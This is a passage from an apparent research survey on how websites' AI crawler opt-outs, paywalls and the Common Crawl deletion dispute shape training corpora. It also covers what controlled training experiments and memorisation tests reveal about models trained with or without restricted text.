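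Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Le Monde* and several other sites allowed OpenAI's crawlers but banned its rivals'. They attribute this to licensing agreements.

### Which outlets block, and what remains

Reputable news sites ban AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the two groups using classifications from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that the reputable group's share was 23% in September 2023, while the misinformation group's stayed below 10% throughout.

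The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller for blocks at the server. When the researchers sent requests under two names associated with Anthropic, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both. Nearly half of the reputable sites that refused had matching robots.txt rules, compared with under 2% of the misinformation sites that refused. Many of the misinformation sites' blocks may come from default settings at hosting or security companies, like the security rule that shut Common Crawl out of more than half a million sites in 2023.

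Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% banned GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. By political position, 58.0% of neutral outlets banned it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. This only partly confirms the other study because both relied on Media Bias/Fact Check. Popularity may also explain some of the difference, since larger sites block more often and have more staff to manage crawlers.

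For a second measure that did not depend on these ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used about 15,200 websites that earlier researchers had scored by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% banned GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. In September 2022, before the first wave, balanced and partisan sites had banned Common Crawl's crawler at nearly equal rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

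These differences could change a corpus's makeup even if its size stays the same. Common Crawl decides how many pages to fetch, and its monthly release contained 2.29 billion pages in November 2025 and 2.2 billion in November 2026. When a newspaper bans the crawler, pages from other sites replace the newspaper's pages. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from sites with partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, and the share from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

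Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused this shift, and two of their results make it look less alarming. They call the sites with one-sided audiences "hyperpartisan", but the word pairs most typical of the Democratic group include "Grants" with "NIH" (the American medical research agency) and "Student" with "Yale", which suggests that the group contains university websites as well as political commentary. They also scored samples of FineWeb for educational quality, and the share of tokens that passed the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Training experiments would be needed to show whether opt-outs make a model worse.

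### What a robots.txt audit misses

A ban in robots.txt is only a request, so an audit needs separate evidence about whether crawlers comply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. But Mehri and colleagues report that, in one of those studies, compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Tobitt also quotes Anthony Katsur, the head of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, who said that its review of publishers' files had found many typos and misconfigurations.

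Text can also reach a developer indirectly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the example of a site that bans GPTBot but permits the robot that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. If the fetched text appears in a conversation, and OpenAI trains on conversations, it could still end up in the training data.

Cloudflare's traffic records are evidence of what crawlers actually do. GPTBot accessed 35.46% of the sites Cloudflare protects in one year and 28.97% the next, although it made far more requests in the second year. Cloudflare attributes the drop partly to customers blocking GPTBot. The company sells blocking tools, and its customers are not a random sample of the web, but these figures do not depend on crawlers obeying sites' rules.

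Owners also state objections in places that robots.txt audits don't check. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) used several methods to examine DataComp CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions from the web, including checks for copyright notices, watermarks and metadata inside the image files. Each method found a largely different set of objections, so an audit that uses only one method will probably undercount them.

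Paywalls and login walls are the largest omission. Longpre and colleagues' annotators did record paywalls, and found them on 24.6% of the largest sites but only 1.6% of the random ones. Sites with paywalls supplied 4.1% of the tokens in C4, 4.9% in RefinedWeb and 10.8% in Dolma. The annotators recorded only whether a site had a paywall, so these percentages don't measure how much of the text was subscriber-only. The tokens may come from free articles, teasers or full articles that a soft paywall failed to hide. The annotators also counted paywalls only once, so the figures don't show a trend.

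None of these audits measured login walls. A site that moves its text behind a login usually drops out of the next corpus, so an audit that samples that corpus will not include it.

### Reddit and X

Social media platforms, an important source of informal writing, have closed more completely than newspapers. Longpre and colleagues estimate that social media and forums make up 1.6% of randomly chosen sites but about 5% of the tokens in C4 and RefinedWeb and 15% in Dolma, although the margin of error is wide.

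Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers in general, but continued to admit companies it had agreements with. People can still read most Reddit discussions without an account, so the barriers to a crawler are robots.txt, server-side blocking and the threat of a lawsuit.

In June 2023 Twitter, now X, stopped showing posts to people who were not logged in. Its owner, Elon Musk, blamed companies that were copying its data. The company soon made individual posts public again, but visitors without an account still see much less than members do. Later that year it changed its terms to prohibit crawling without written consent.

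Reddit and X decide which developers get their users' posts, and both companies profit from that control. Reddit sells access, and Elon Musk's AI company trains on posts from X.

PPC Land reports that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breaking Reddit's user agreement by training on its content without permission. The complaint cites research in which Anthropic staff, including chief executive Dario Amodei, acknowledged using Reddit comments. *Web Data Diminishes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an allegation that the AI search company Perplexity took Reddit's data from Google's search results. If that is true, a platform cannot fully shut out crawlers while it lets a search engine index its content.

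### The Common Crawl dispute

Paywalled articles have also reached developers through Common Crawl. On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, which reported on a search of Common Crawl's archives. According to PPC Land, Reisner found millions of articles from publications that normally charge readers, including *The Economist*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The New York Times*, *The New Yorker* and The Atlantic itself.

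The crawler could get the paywalled articles without a password because these publishers used soft paywalls, which do not stop a program that runs no scripts. Publishers often accept this weakness because it lets search engines index their articles and casual readers see a few for free.

Reisner's more serious charge was that Common Crawl had misled publishers who asked it to delete their work. *The New York Times* made such a request in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner still found many of the newspaper's articles in the archives. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of the content had been removed. Common Crawl told other publishers that 50% of their content had been removed,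 then 70%, then 80%.

Other evidence contradicted these assurances. The storage system records when each file last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website also returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Reisner found similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

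Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). He denies lying to publishers and says the crawler does not log in to sites, go behind paywalls or evade restrictions. He also says the archive's file format does not allow edits after publication without breaking the files' integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. By his account, a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and is not meant as proof of deletion.

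The reply concedes Reisner's main factual point, that the articles are still in the files. It also makes the lawyer's "approximately 50%" hard to understand, unless "removed" meant removed from the index. The disagreement about paywalls is partly about wording. Common Crawl does not break through hard paywalls, and there is no evidence that it tries to. But it cannot back up Skrenta's statement that "We do not scrape paywalled material", because its crawler cannot detect a soft paywall, as its Greg Lindahl has said.

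Skrenta told Reisner that publishers who did not want their work on the internet should not have put it there. Publishers' trade bodies have since directly disputed the idea that publishers should be responsible for keeping their work out of crawls.

In September 2025, Common Crawl started an opt-out registry, a public list of the legal requests it had received. It said that many users of its data did not know about these requests. Users can still download everything and decide for themselves whether to follow the requests. On 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it delete content on request, prohibit AI use in its terms, and add a clear warning to the registry. Bloomberg reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out through the letter.

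PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl* (2026) describes the letter in detail. Some members said they had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier without result. The letter also points out that companies or people closely tied to AI developers or data brokers supplied over 60% of Common Crawl's donations in 2024. Skrenta maintains that AI companies' donations cover a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs and buy no influence. The alliance also argues that Common Crawl tacitly admits that using its data for AI is unlawful, because its terms make users cover its legal costs if their AI work leads to a copyright claim. This argument is weak because organisations commonly protect themselves against claims they expect to win.

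In June 2026, Digital Content Next, which represents many major American publishers, sent Common Crawl a formal letter demanding that it stop collecting, keeping and sharing members' protected content, including subscriber-only articles, and remove what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The group argued that Common Crawl should have asked first because "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Its lawyers were also examining whether the statements about removal amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop standards for expressing publishers' preferences. Common Crawl has continued its crawls every month since.

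Even full compliance would leave much of this text in copies that have already been distributed. According to PPC Land, other organisations have made more than 50 training datasets from Common Crawl, and users have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Deleting the original files would still stop new developers from getting the articles from Common Crawl itself, but it would also make the archive less useful to researchers who need an unaltered record.

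Publishers also accuse intermediaries other than Common Crawl. Law360 reports that *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers have called Brave Software, which runs a browser and a search engine, a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI companies for training.

### Publishers and the Internet Archive

Publishers' concern about intermediaries has spread to the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine. In April 2024, bans on its crawler affected only 3.2% of the tokens on the largest C4 sites, according to Longpre and colleagues. But among sites that banned at least one other crawler on their list, 32.3% also banned the Archive's. Some of these sites had probably banned all crawlers with one general rule, which is easier to write than a list of names.

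More recent blocks are deliberate. In August 2025, Reddit said it would let the Wayback Machine archive only Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, *The New York Times* has started blocking the Internet Archive with technical measures that go beyond robots.txt, and *The Guardian* seems to be doing something similar. The *Times*, like Reddit, says it is responding to AI companies scraping its content.

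The EFF replies that publishers are punishing an organisation that builds no commercial AI. The Wayback Machine has more than a trillion archived pages, and journalists, researchers and courts use it every day. Newspapers sometimes change or delete articles without saying so, and the archived copy may be the only evidence of the original wording. Archive staff say Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, in 249 languages. The EFF also argues that copying for search and preservation is well-established fair use, whatever the courts decide about AI training.

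The publishers' concern is reasonable, though, given what happened with Common Crawl, which is also a nonprofit archive that trains no commercial chatbots. Developers can take text more easily from Common Crawl, which offers whole crawls for bulk download, than from the Wayback Machine, where people mostly look up one page at a time. A program can still automate those lookups, so the Archive could probably meet much of the concern by limiting automated requests. Blocking the Archive at the newspaper's own server does more harm, because the Archive cannot later save pages that have since changed or vanished.

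Blocking the Internet Archive could also make future audits less complete. Longpre et al. and Steinacker-Olsztyn et al. both used the Archive's copies to reconstruct the history of robots.txt rules, and Longpre et al. had to exclude every site whose old pages they could not retrieve from the Wayback Machine. If the publishers that restrict AI crawlers most also block the Archive, future audits will lack records for the sites they most need to cover.

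## Training experiments: what a model loses without restricted text

Audits estimate how much text a developer would give up by respecting websites' opt-outs, but not how much worse the resulting model would be. To measure that, researchers train matched models, one with a class of restricted text and one without, and compare their scores on the same tests.

### How a matched comparison works

The models in a matched pair have the same design and the same number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. They also process the same number of tokens, because a model that trains for longer usually scores higher whatever the text. The model trained without the restricted text therefore has to make up the missing tokens with other documents or by repeating the ones it has. The experiment measures how much better the restricted text is than this replacement, which is usually another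 web page in English but may be a third pass over the same page in a small language.

Some researchers take a partly trained model and continue its training with and without the restricted text, which costs much less than training from scratch. However, the result depends on what the model had already learned.

The experiments also differ in what they count as restricted. Some remove pages that crawlers collected freely before the owners objected. Others remove everything without an open licence. Only the Norwegian experiment adds a large amount of text that a crawler could not have collected.

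### Norway's protected books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers told the government they were concerned about language models training on their work, and demanded compensation if this happened. The Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted evidence on which to base a payment scheme, so it asked the National Library to measure what the work contributes to the models. The library set up the Mímir project with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and de la Rosa and colleagues report the results.

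Most of the protected text came from the library's legal deposit scans, and the rest from agreements with media companies. The publishers' organisations consented to the experiment, which also relied on provisions in Norwegian copyright law for research on language technology and data mining. The researchers promised not to release any model trained on the protected text.

The researchers built two corpora. The base corpus, of 40.1 billion words, contained web pages, Wikipedia, government documents, computer code, and books and newspapers whose copyright had expired. The extended corpus, of 82.1 billion words, added books and newspapers still under copyright, along with other material to keep the proportions of Norwegian, English, Swedish, Danish and code roughly constant. Copyrighted books and newspapers account for only about 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words, so comparing the two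 corpora does not isolate their effect.

The project trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. Four were core models. Two of these started from scratch, one on each corpus, and two started from Mistral 7B, which had been trained mainly on English. All four received the same amount of training, about three passes through the base corpus or two through the extended one. To measure the effect of each kind of text, the researchers then trained nine copies of the from-scratch base model for 10,000 more steps, each on a different subset, such as newspapers, fiction or translated books. The last four models were copies of the core models with extra training on nearly 5,000 written instructions.

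The tests had 28 tasks grouped into nine skills, including world knowledge, reading comprehension, summarising, translation, and command of Norwegian grammar, commas and idioms. Each skill had a score from 0 to 100, and the table gives the total.

| Model | Total score (maximum 900) | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus, from scratch | 414.0 | – |
| Extended corpus, from scratch | 441.8 | +6.7% |
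| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Base, then all books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Base, then non-fiction | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no further training | 448.0 | +8.2% |
| Mistral 7B, then base corpus | 480.3 | +16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, then extended corpus | 483.0 | +16.7% |

Newspapers helped most on these tests, mainly as a source of carefully edited Norwegian rather than facts. They raised the model's score for command of Norwegian from 38.3 to 58.2 and its translation score from 41.6 to 52.9. The other seven skills fell by nearly five points combined, though world knowledge rose by less than half a point.

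Non-fiction also improved the model's Norwegian by 14 points but lowered its reading comprehension by 6. Fiction lowered the total score but made the model's own writing more varied. The lower score is weak evidence that novels are useless for training, because none of the 28 tasks measures storytelling or an understanding of plot. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that do. The models could also take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of a novel, so the experiment could not detect any benefit from a book's length.

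The researchers also did not compare the results for individual subsets with the base model trained for 10,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so part of the newspapers' gain may come from longer training. The score fell after training on fiction, so extra steps do not guarantee an improvement, but the size of the newspaper effect is uncertain.

Adding the protected text improved a model trained from scratch by 28 points, but a model that started from Mistral 7B by only 2.7. Mistral 7B without any further training beat both from-scratch models. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the amount of training text matters more than its quality, and a model that starts from Mistral 7B has effectively been trained on far more. The other is that Mistral's training data may already have included similar material. Developers outside the company cannot tell which is right because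 Mistral has not disclosed that data.

Instruction training also narrowed the gap between the two models trained from scratch, from 28 points to 13. Rights holders still took the results seriously, and some demanded that agreements covering newspapers in the base corpus be reinterpreted, so the project could not release its original base models. It removed about a billion words from the corpus and trained replacements, which performed equally well. In August 2026, the library launched models trained partly on protected newspapers, with state money to compensate the papers, as Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports.

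### The Data Compliance Gap

For English, the closest equivalent comes from two Swiss universities. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, proposed a measure of what a developer loses by respecting robots.txt, which they call the Data Compliance Gap. They define it in words, and as a formula it is:

Data Compliance Gap = score of the model trained on all the text − score of the model trained only on permitted text

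A positive gap means that complying with the restrictions made the model worse, provided the two models are otherwise identical. The size of the gap depends on the test, the model's size and the amount of training.

The researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every document from a site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, disallowed any AI crawler on their list. Common Crawl had followed the rules in force when it collected these pages, but the site owners had since changed them. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. The researchers then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version, for 100 billion tokens each.

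On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%, a difference that is effectively zero. The compliant model's lead comes from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%. Each question there has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on everything would lead by 0.3 points.

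Fan and colleagues then simulated every news publisher opting out. They removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant corpus, which cut about another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model. It averaged 42.6% and also did no worse on questions about facts that change over time or about political claims, where news should matter most.

They attribute this to the same information appearing elsewhere. They searched both corpora for runs of 50 words that also appeared in pages from nytimes.com, and found them in 0.354% of documents before the filter and 0.267% after it, so about three quarters of the overlap survived. Much of it came from other sites, including personal blogs, that had republished articles, so a newspaper can block every crawler and still have some of its reporting in the next corpus.

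In this first comparison, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think this is because scientific and medical sites contain many tables, while newspaper articles may help a model resist falsehoods.

The loss was clearer in medicine. To save compute, the researchers continued training a compliant model that had already processed 1.6 trillion tokens, giving it 100 billion more with or without medical text from sites that had opted out. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the model scored 63.0% with the extra text and 61.4% without it, a gap of 1.6 points. On a set of claims about public health and science, it scored 46.9% with the text and 44.5% without it, a gap of 2.4 points. Adding back news text, or mathematics and science text, made no consistent difference.

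One likely reason is the amount of text. Among the 50 largest sites that the filter removed, the medical ones supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. Medical facts are probably also harder to find elsewhere. Hundreds of outlets report an election result, but the details of a drug trial may appear only in the original paper and a few summaries.

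The medical gap is still small. When Fan and colleagues added text from an unrelated field, scores in the same round of tests moved by up to 1.1 points, which gives an idea of the noise. An earlier round with a less trained model showed no gain on PubMedQA. A developer could probably also recover some of the lost text without asking permission. BioMed Central, one of the removed medical sites, publishes openly licensed journals. PubMed Central, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, distributes openly licensed articles separately.

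### Models built only on permitted text

Some developers have built complete models from text they consider permitted. The largest is Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project applied the January 2025 opt-outs to its whole web corpus, including pages crawled as early as 2013. It checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English-language sites and the million largest sites in other languages, and treated text as usable where it could not find a file. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

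Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. On tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5%, close to 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. It fell well behind both on tests of factual knowledge, scoring 58.9% against 66.7% for Llama and 72.5% for Qwen. One would expect this pattern if blocked sites held facts that were hard to find elsewhere.

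The smaller Apertus model fits that account less well. It averaged 56.9% on the factual tests, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 53.2%. The large Apertus model, almost nine times the size, scored only 2 points higher than the small one, while the gap between the two Llama models was 13.5 points. Missing text could explain this, because only a large model has room to remember facts that appear once or twice, so only a large model would score lower without them. Apertus's training could also explain it. Its developers left some tokens out of the learning process so that the model cannot recite its sources, and they devoted about 40% of the corpus to languages other than English. Nobody trained an otherwise identical 70-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text, so the scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

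A stricter standard is to use only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, so a robots.txt file that doesn't block crawlers is not enough. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, American court decisions, patents, old books, video transcripts and software. They left out OpenAlex, one of the sources of Common Corpus, to avoid what they call licence laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant.

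Kandpal and colleagues first trained matched models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other open collections on every test. One of those collections, Common Corpus, contains much less English text, though, and the tests were in English. The Common Pile model also beat the model trained on FineWeb, which includes pages regardless of copyright status, on school science and academic knowledge, but the FineWeb model did better on most other tests.

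The Common Pile model's weak points were HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and PIQA, which asks how to do practical things. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, which their corpus mostly lacks. Much of the performance lost under a strict licensing rule thus comes from excluding ordinary web pages. Most bloggers and hobbyists have never put up a paywall or objected to a crawler, but few have given their work an open licence.

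The project then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's original Llama, on over half of the tests. The second, trained on two trillion, was competitive with Llama 2. The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since trained models on far more tokens. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion, did better than both Comma models on most tests. The Common Pile is too small for training on that scale. Even to reach two trillion tokens, the project had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and earlier research suggests that each further repetition helps less.

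Developers working in smaller languages run short of permitted text sooner, and some have turned to licensing. GPT-NL, a Dutch model, follows a stricter rule than the Common Pile. According to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), it excludes Wikipedia because the site's licence requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms. The project added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners. TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that archives from more than 30 newspapers and other news titles would roughly double the project's high-quality Dutch text.

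It is unclear whether this was enough. CENL's *kb becomes launching partner of gpt nl* reports that a test version reached selected partners in February 2026, with a public release expected at the end of the year. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that news archives and government records, however large, lack the variety of subjects and styles found on the open web. The Common Pile's poor results on everyday reasoning support this argument.

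### What small models and standard tests can miss

Most of the evidence that models do not lose much without restricted text comes from models much smaller than commercial ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models of about a billion parameters learn less and give noisier scores, and that larger models memorise more. A small model has to use its parameters for patterns that occur often, so it may never learn a fact from a single article, in which case removing the article would not reduce what it knows.

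One test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek-R1 drafted from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so neither knew much of the newspaper's content, and a difference of 14 questions could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles. It may have found some of the questions easy to guess because it wrote them, but GPT-4o, which didn't write them, scored 89.8%. An experiment with larger models might well show a bigger gap between training with and without restricted text.

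The tests themselves also avoid restricted text, sometimes deliberately. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers often appear on only a few websites. It removed every question whose reference pages belonged to a publisher that had used the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Only 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu were opted out, so obscure facts may be concentrated on sites that block AI crawlers. The original question writers may also have preferred well-known sources, which block more often. Either way, a model could lose the knowledge covered by the removed questions without scoring lower on the revised test.

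Short-answer tests also capture little of what books contribute to a model. *Stacked from One* (2026) presents a method for letting a model read more text at once, and compares versions trained with and without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that disappeared from its public hosts after allegations of infringement. The versions trained without it were worse at predicting long texts. The paper suggests that well-structured writing by professional authors made the difference. That may be right, but one of the test sets consists of old books, and training on books naturally helps a model predict books. The result is still a reason not to extend the Norwegian finding on fiction to long documents.

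The starting model can also hide a loss, as Mistral 7B did in Norway. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a biomedical model whose final training stage used only openly licensed articles, and a private version that also used 1,226 articles under other terms. The developer kept the second version private because the law is unsettled on whether anyone may openly release a model trained on such articles. The public version began from an earlier model trained on research abstracts whose licences nobody had checked individually. Two models that share such a starting point may both have been trained on some of the text that the comparison is meant to withhold.

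These experiments measured opt-outs as of January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more sites have opted out since, so an 8% filter probably understates how much a developer who obeys today's rules would give up.

### Where other text fills the gap, and where it may not

For general-purpose English models, restricted text so far looks replaceable. Removing 8% of a web corpus did not change general scores, and neither did also removing most news sites. Comma, which was trained without most of the copyrighted web, matched other models of its generation. Developers who respect opt-outs can use other pages instead, and much of the missing information still appears in copies and summaries. Newspapers and AI companies dispute in court how much news text mattered to commercial models. These experiments suggest that no single publisher is essential to a model's general ability.

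That reasoning works less well for small languages because it assumes there are unused pages to add. In the Norwegian study, both corpora already contained all the Norwegian web text that survived cleaning, so the protected books and newspapers replaced repeated text, and the model improved by 6.7%. A developer with only Norwegian text would therefore have good reason to want them. A developer who can start from a strong English model has less reason, since the advantage then shrank to less than 1%. But starting from someone else's model means relying on its undisclosed training data, which defeats the purpose of a project such as GPT-NL.

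The evidence for specialist fields comes from one pair of small models. The one trained without restricted text scored about two points lower on two medical tests. A lower score is what one would expect, and the factual scores of Apertus are consistent with it. Law, engineering and the sciences may have similar gaps, but Fan and colleagues' only science test used questions from school and introductory college textbooks, and all their models scored about 90% on it.

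The argument that models lose recent and local facts without restricted text rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Newspapers are often the first to publish a fact and sometimes the only ones. But removing news made no difference on the tests that seemed most likely to reveal a loss, which used Wikipedia edits and claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Many websites cover those subjects. A better test would ask about court cases and council decisions that only one local newspaper reported, and would use a model large enough to remember them.

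## Tests of finished models and court disclosures: restricted text that was used anyway

Nobody outside a company can run matched training experiments on its commercial models, and the leading developers disclose little about their training data. To find out whether restricted text went into a finished model, outsiders can test the model or wait for a lawsuit in which a court orders the developer to hand over its records.

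### Testing whether a model recognises a passage

Membership inference means working out, from a model's responses to a passage, whether the passage was in its training corpus. Pretraining improves a model's predictions, so a passage that it predicts unusually well may be one it trained on. But some passages, such as legal boilerplate, are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on that exact text, so the tester needs a basis for comparison.

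Suppose a subscriber-only programming manual contains the sentence "Never trust a cache you did not empty yourself." A tester writes three paraphrases, such as "Only rely on a cache that you have cleared", and asks the model which of the four sentences is the original. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The tester repeats the question with the options in a different order, because models tend to favour certain positions, and does the same for many other passages.

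*DE-COP* (2024), by André Duarte and colleagues, introduced a quiz that asks a model to pick an original passage from among paraphrases. A model that picks the original 60% of the time may have trained on the text, or the original may look more natural than the paraphrases. To find out which, the tester gives the same quiz on books published after the model's training data ended. If the model also scores 60% on those, the first score isn't evidence that it trained on the text.

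### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), by Sruly Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, applied the quiz to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books. The publisher shows part of each book free online and keeps the rest for subscribers, so the researchers could compare open and paywalled text from the same books.

The reported measure, AUROC, is here the chance that text the model could have trained on gets a higher quiz score than text published too late for training. A result of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 100% is perfect separation.

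| OpenAI model | Paywalled text | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 50% | about 50% |

The older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised some of the free pages and almost none of the paywalled text, as one would expect from ordinary crawling. GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text much better. Rosenblat and colleagues included GPT-4o mini as a check because its training data ends at the same date as GPT-4o's. If the quiz were only detecting changes in technical writing over time, the smaller model should also have scored above 50%.

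That check is weaker than it looks, because a small model may be worse both at remembering books and at noticing such changes. GPT-4o also recognised the free pages less well than the paywalled ones, which is odd because anyone who copied a whole book would have copied the free pages too, and those pages probably appear in more places online. With only 34 books, some of the difference could be noise. Tim O'Reilly also founded the publisher, so he has an interest in the result.

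Even if OpenAI did train GPT-4o on the paywalled text, the quiz cannot show how it got the text. The researchers found all 34 books in Library Genesis (LibGen), a large shadow library, but acknowledge that ChatGPT users could have pasted passages into their conversations. OpenAI has since told a court that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on LibGen books, but not the other models in the case, including GPT-4o. If both that statement and the quiz result are right, the text came from somewhere else, such as unauthorised copies on ordinary websites.

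Other researchers doubt that membership inference can prove that a model trained on a particular book. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, showed that on many published benchmarks, a simple program could separate "seen" from "unseen" text without consulting the model, for instance by looking for dates. Methods could therefore score well on these benchmarks by spotting newer text. A related paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), argues that a tester can't know how often the method raises a false alarm, because nobody has an otherwise identical model trained without the disputed text. It treats extraction of long passages as sounder evidence.

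### Getting a model to reproduce text

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. For the manual above, the tester would enter "Never trust a cache you" and check whether the model adds "did not empty yourself". Real tests use longer passages, because a model might complete a short sentence by luck.

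Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They worked with models whose parameters anyone can download, so they could read the probability that the model gave each correct token. Multiplying those 50 probabilities gives the chance that the model will produce the whole target:

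chance of exact reproduction = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each token had a probability of 50%, the model would reproduce the target about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 90% per token, it would do so about once in 200. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000, which requires an average of about 87% per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35% chance, so a user who typed the first half would get the exact second half about once in three attempts, which is too often to be luck.

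The researchers covered each book by moving the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They tested 14 models on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, which several developers are known to have trained on. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Cooper and colleagues got it to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by typing only the first few words of the first chapter.

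Failing to extract a book from a model is therefore poor evidence that the developer did not use it. OpenAI says models memorise some texts and not others mainly because of repetition. The same popular passage may appear hundreds of times in different sources, and a model may learn it as if it were a common phrase. OpenAI gives this explanation in its brief in the authors' case, which it refers to in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news publishers' case.

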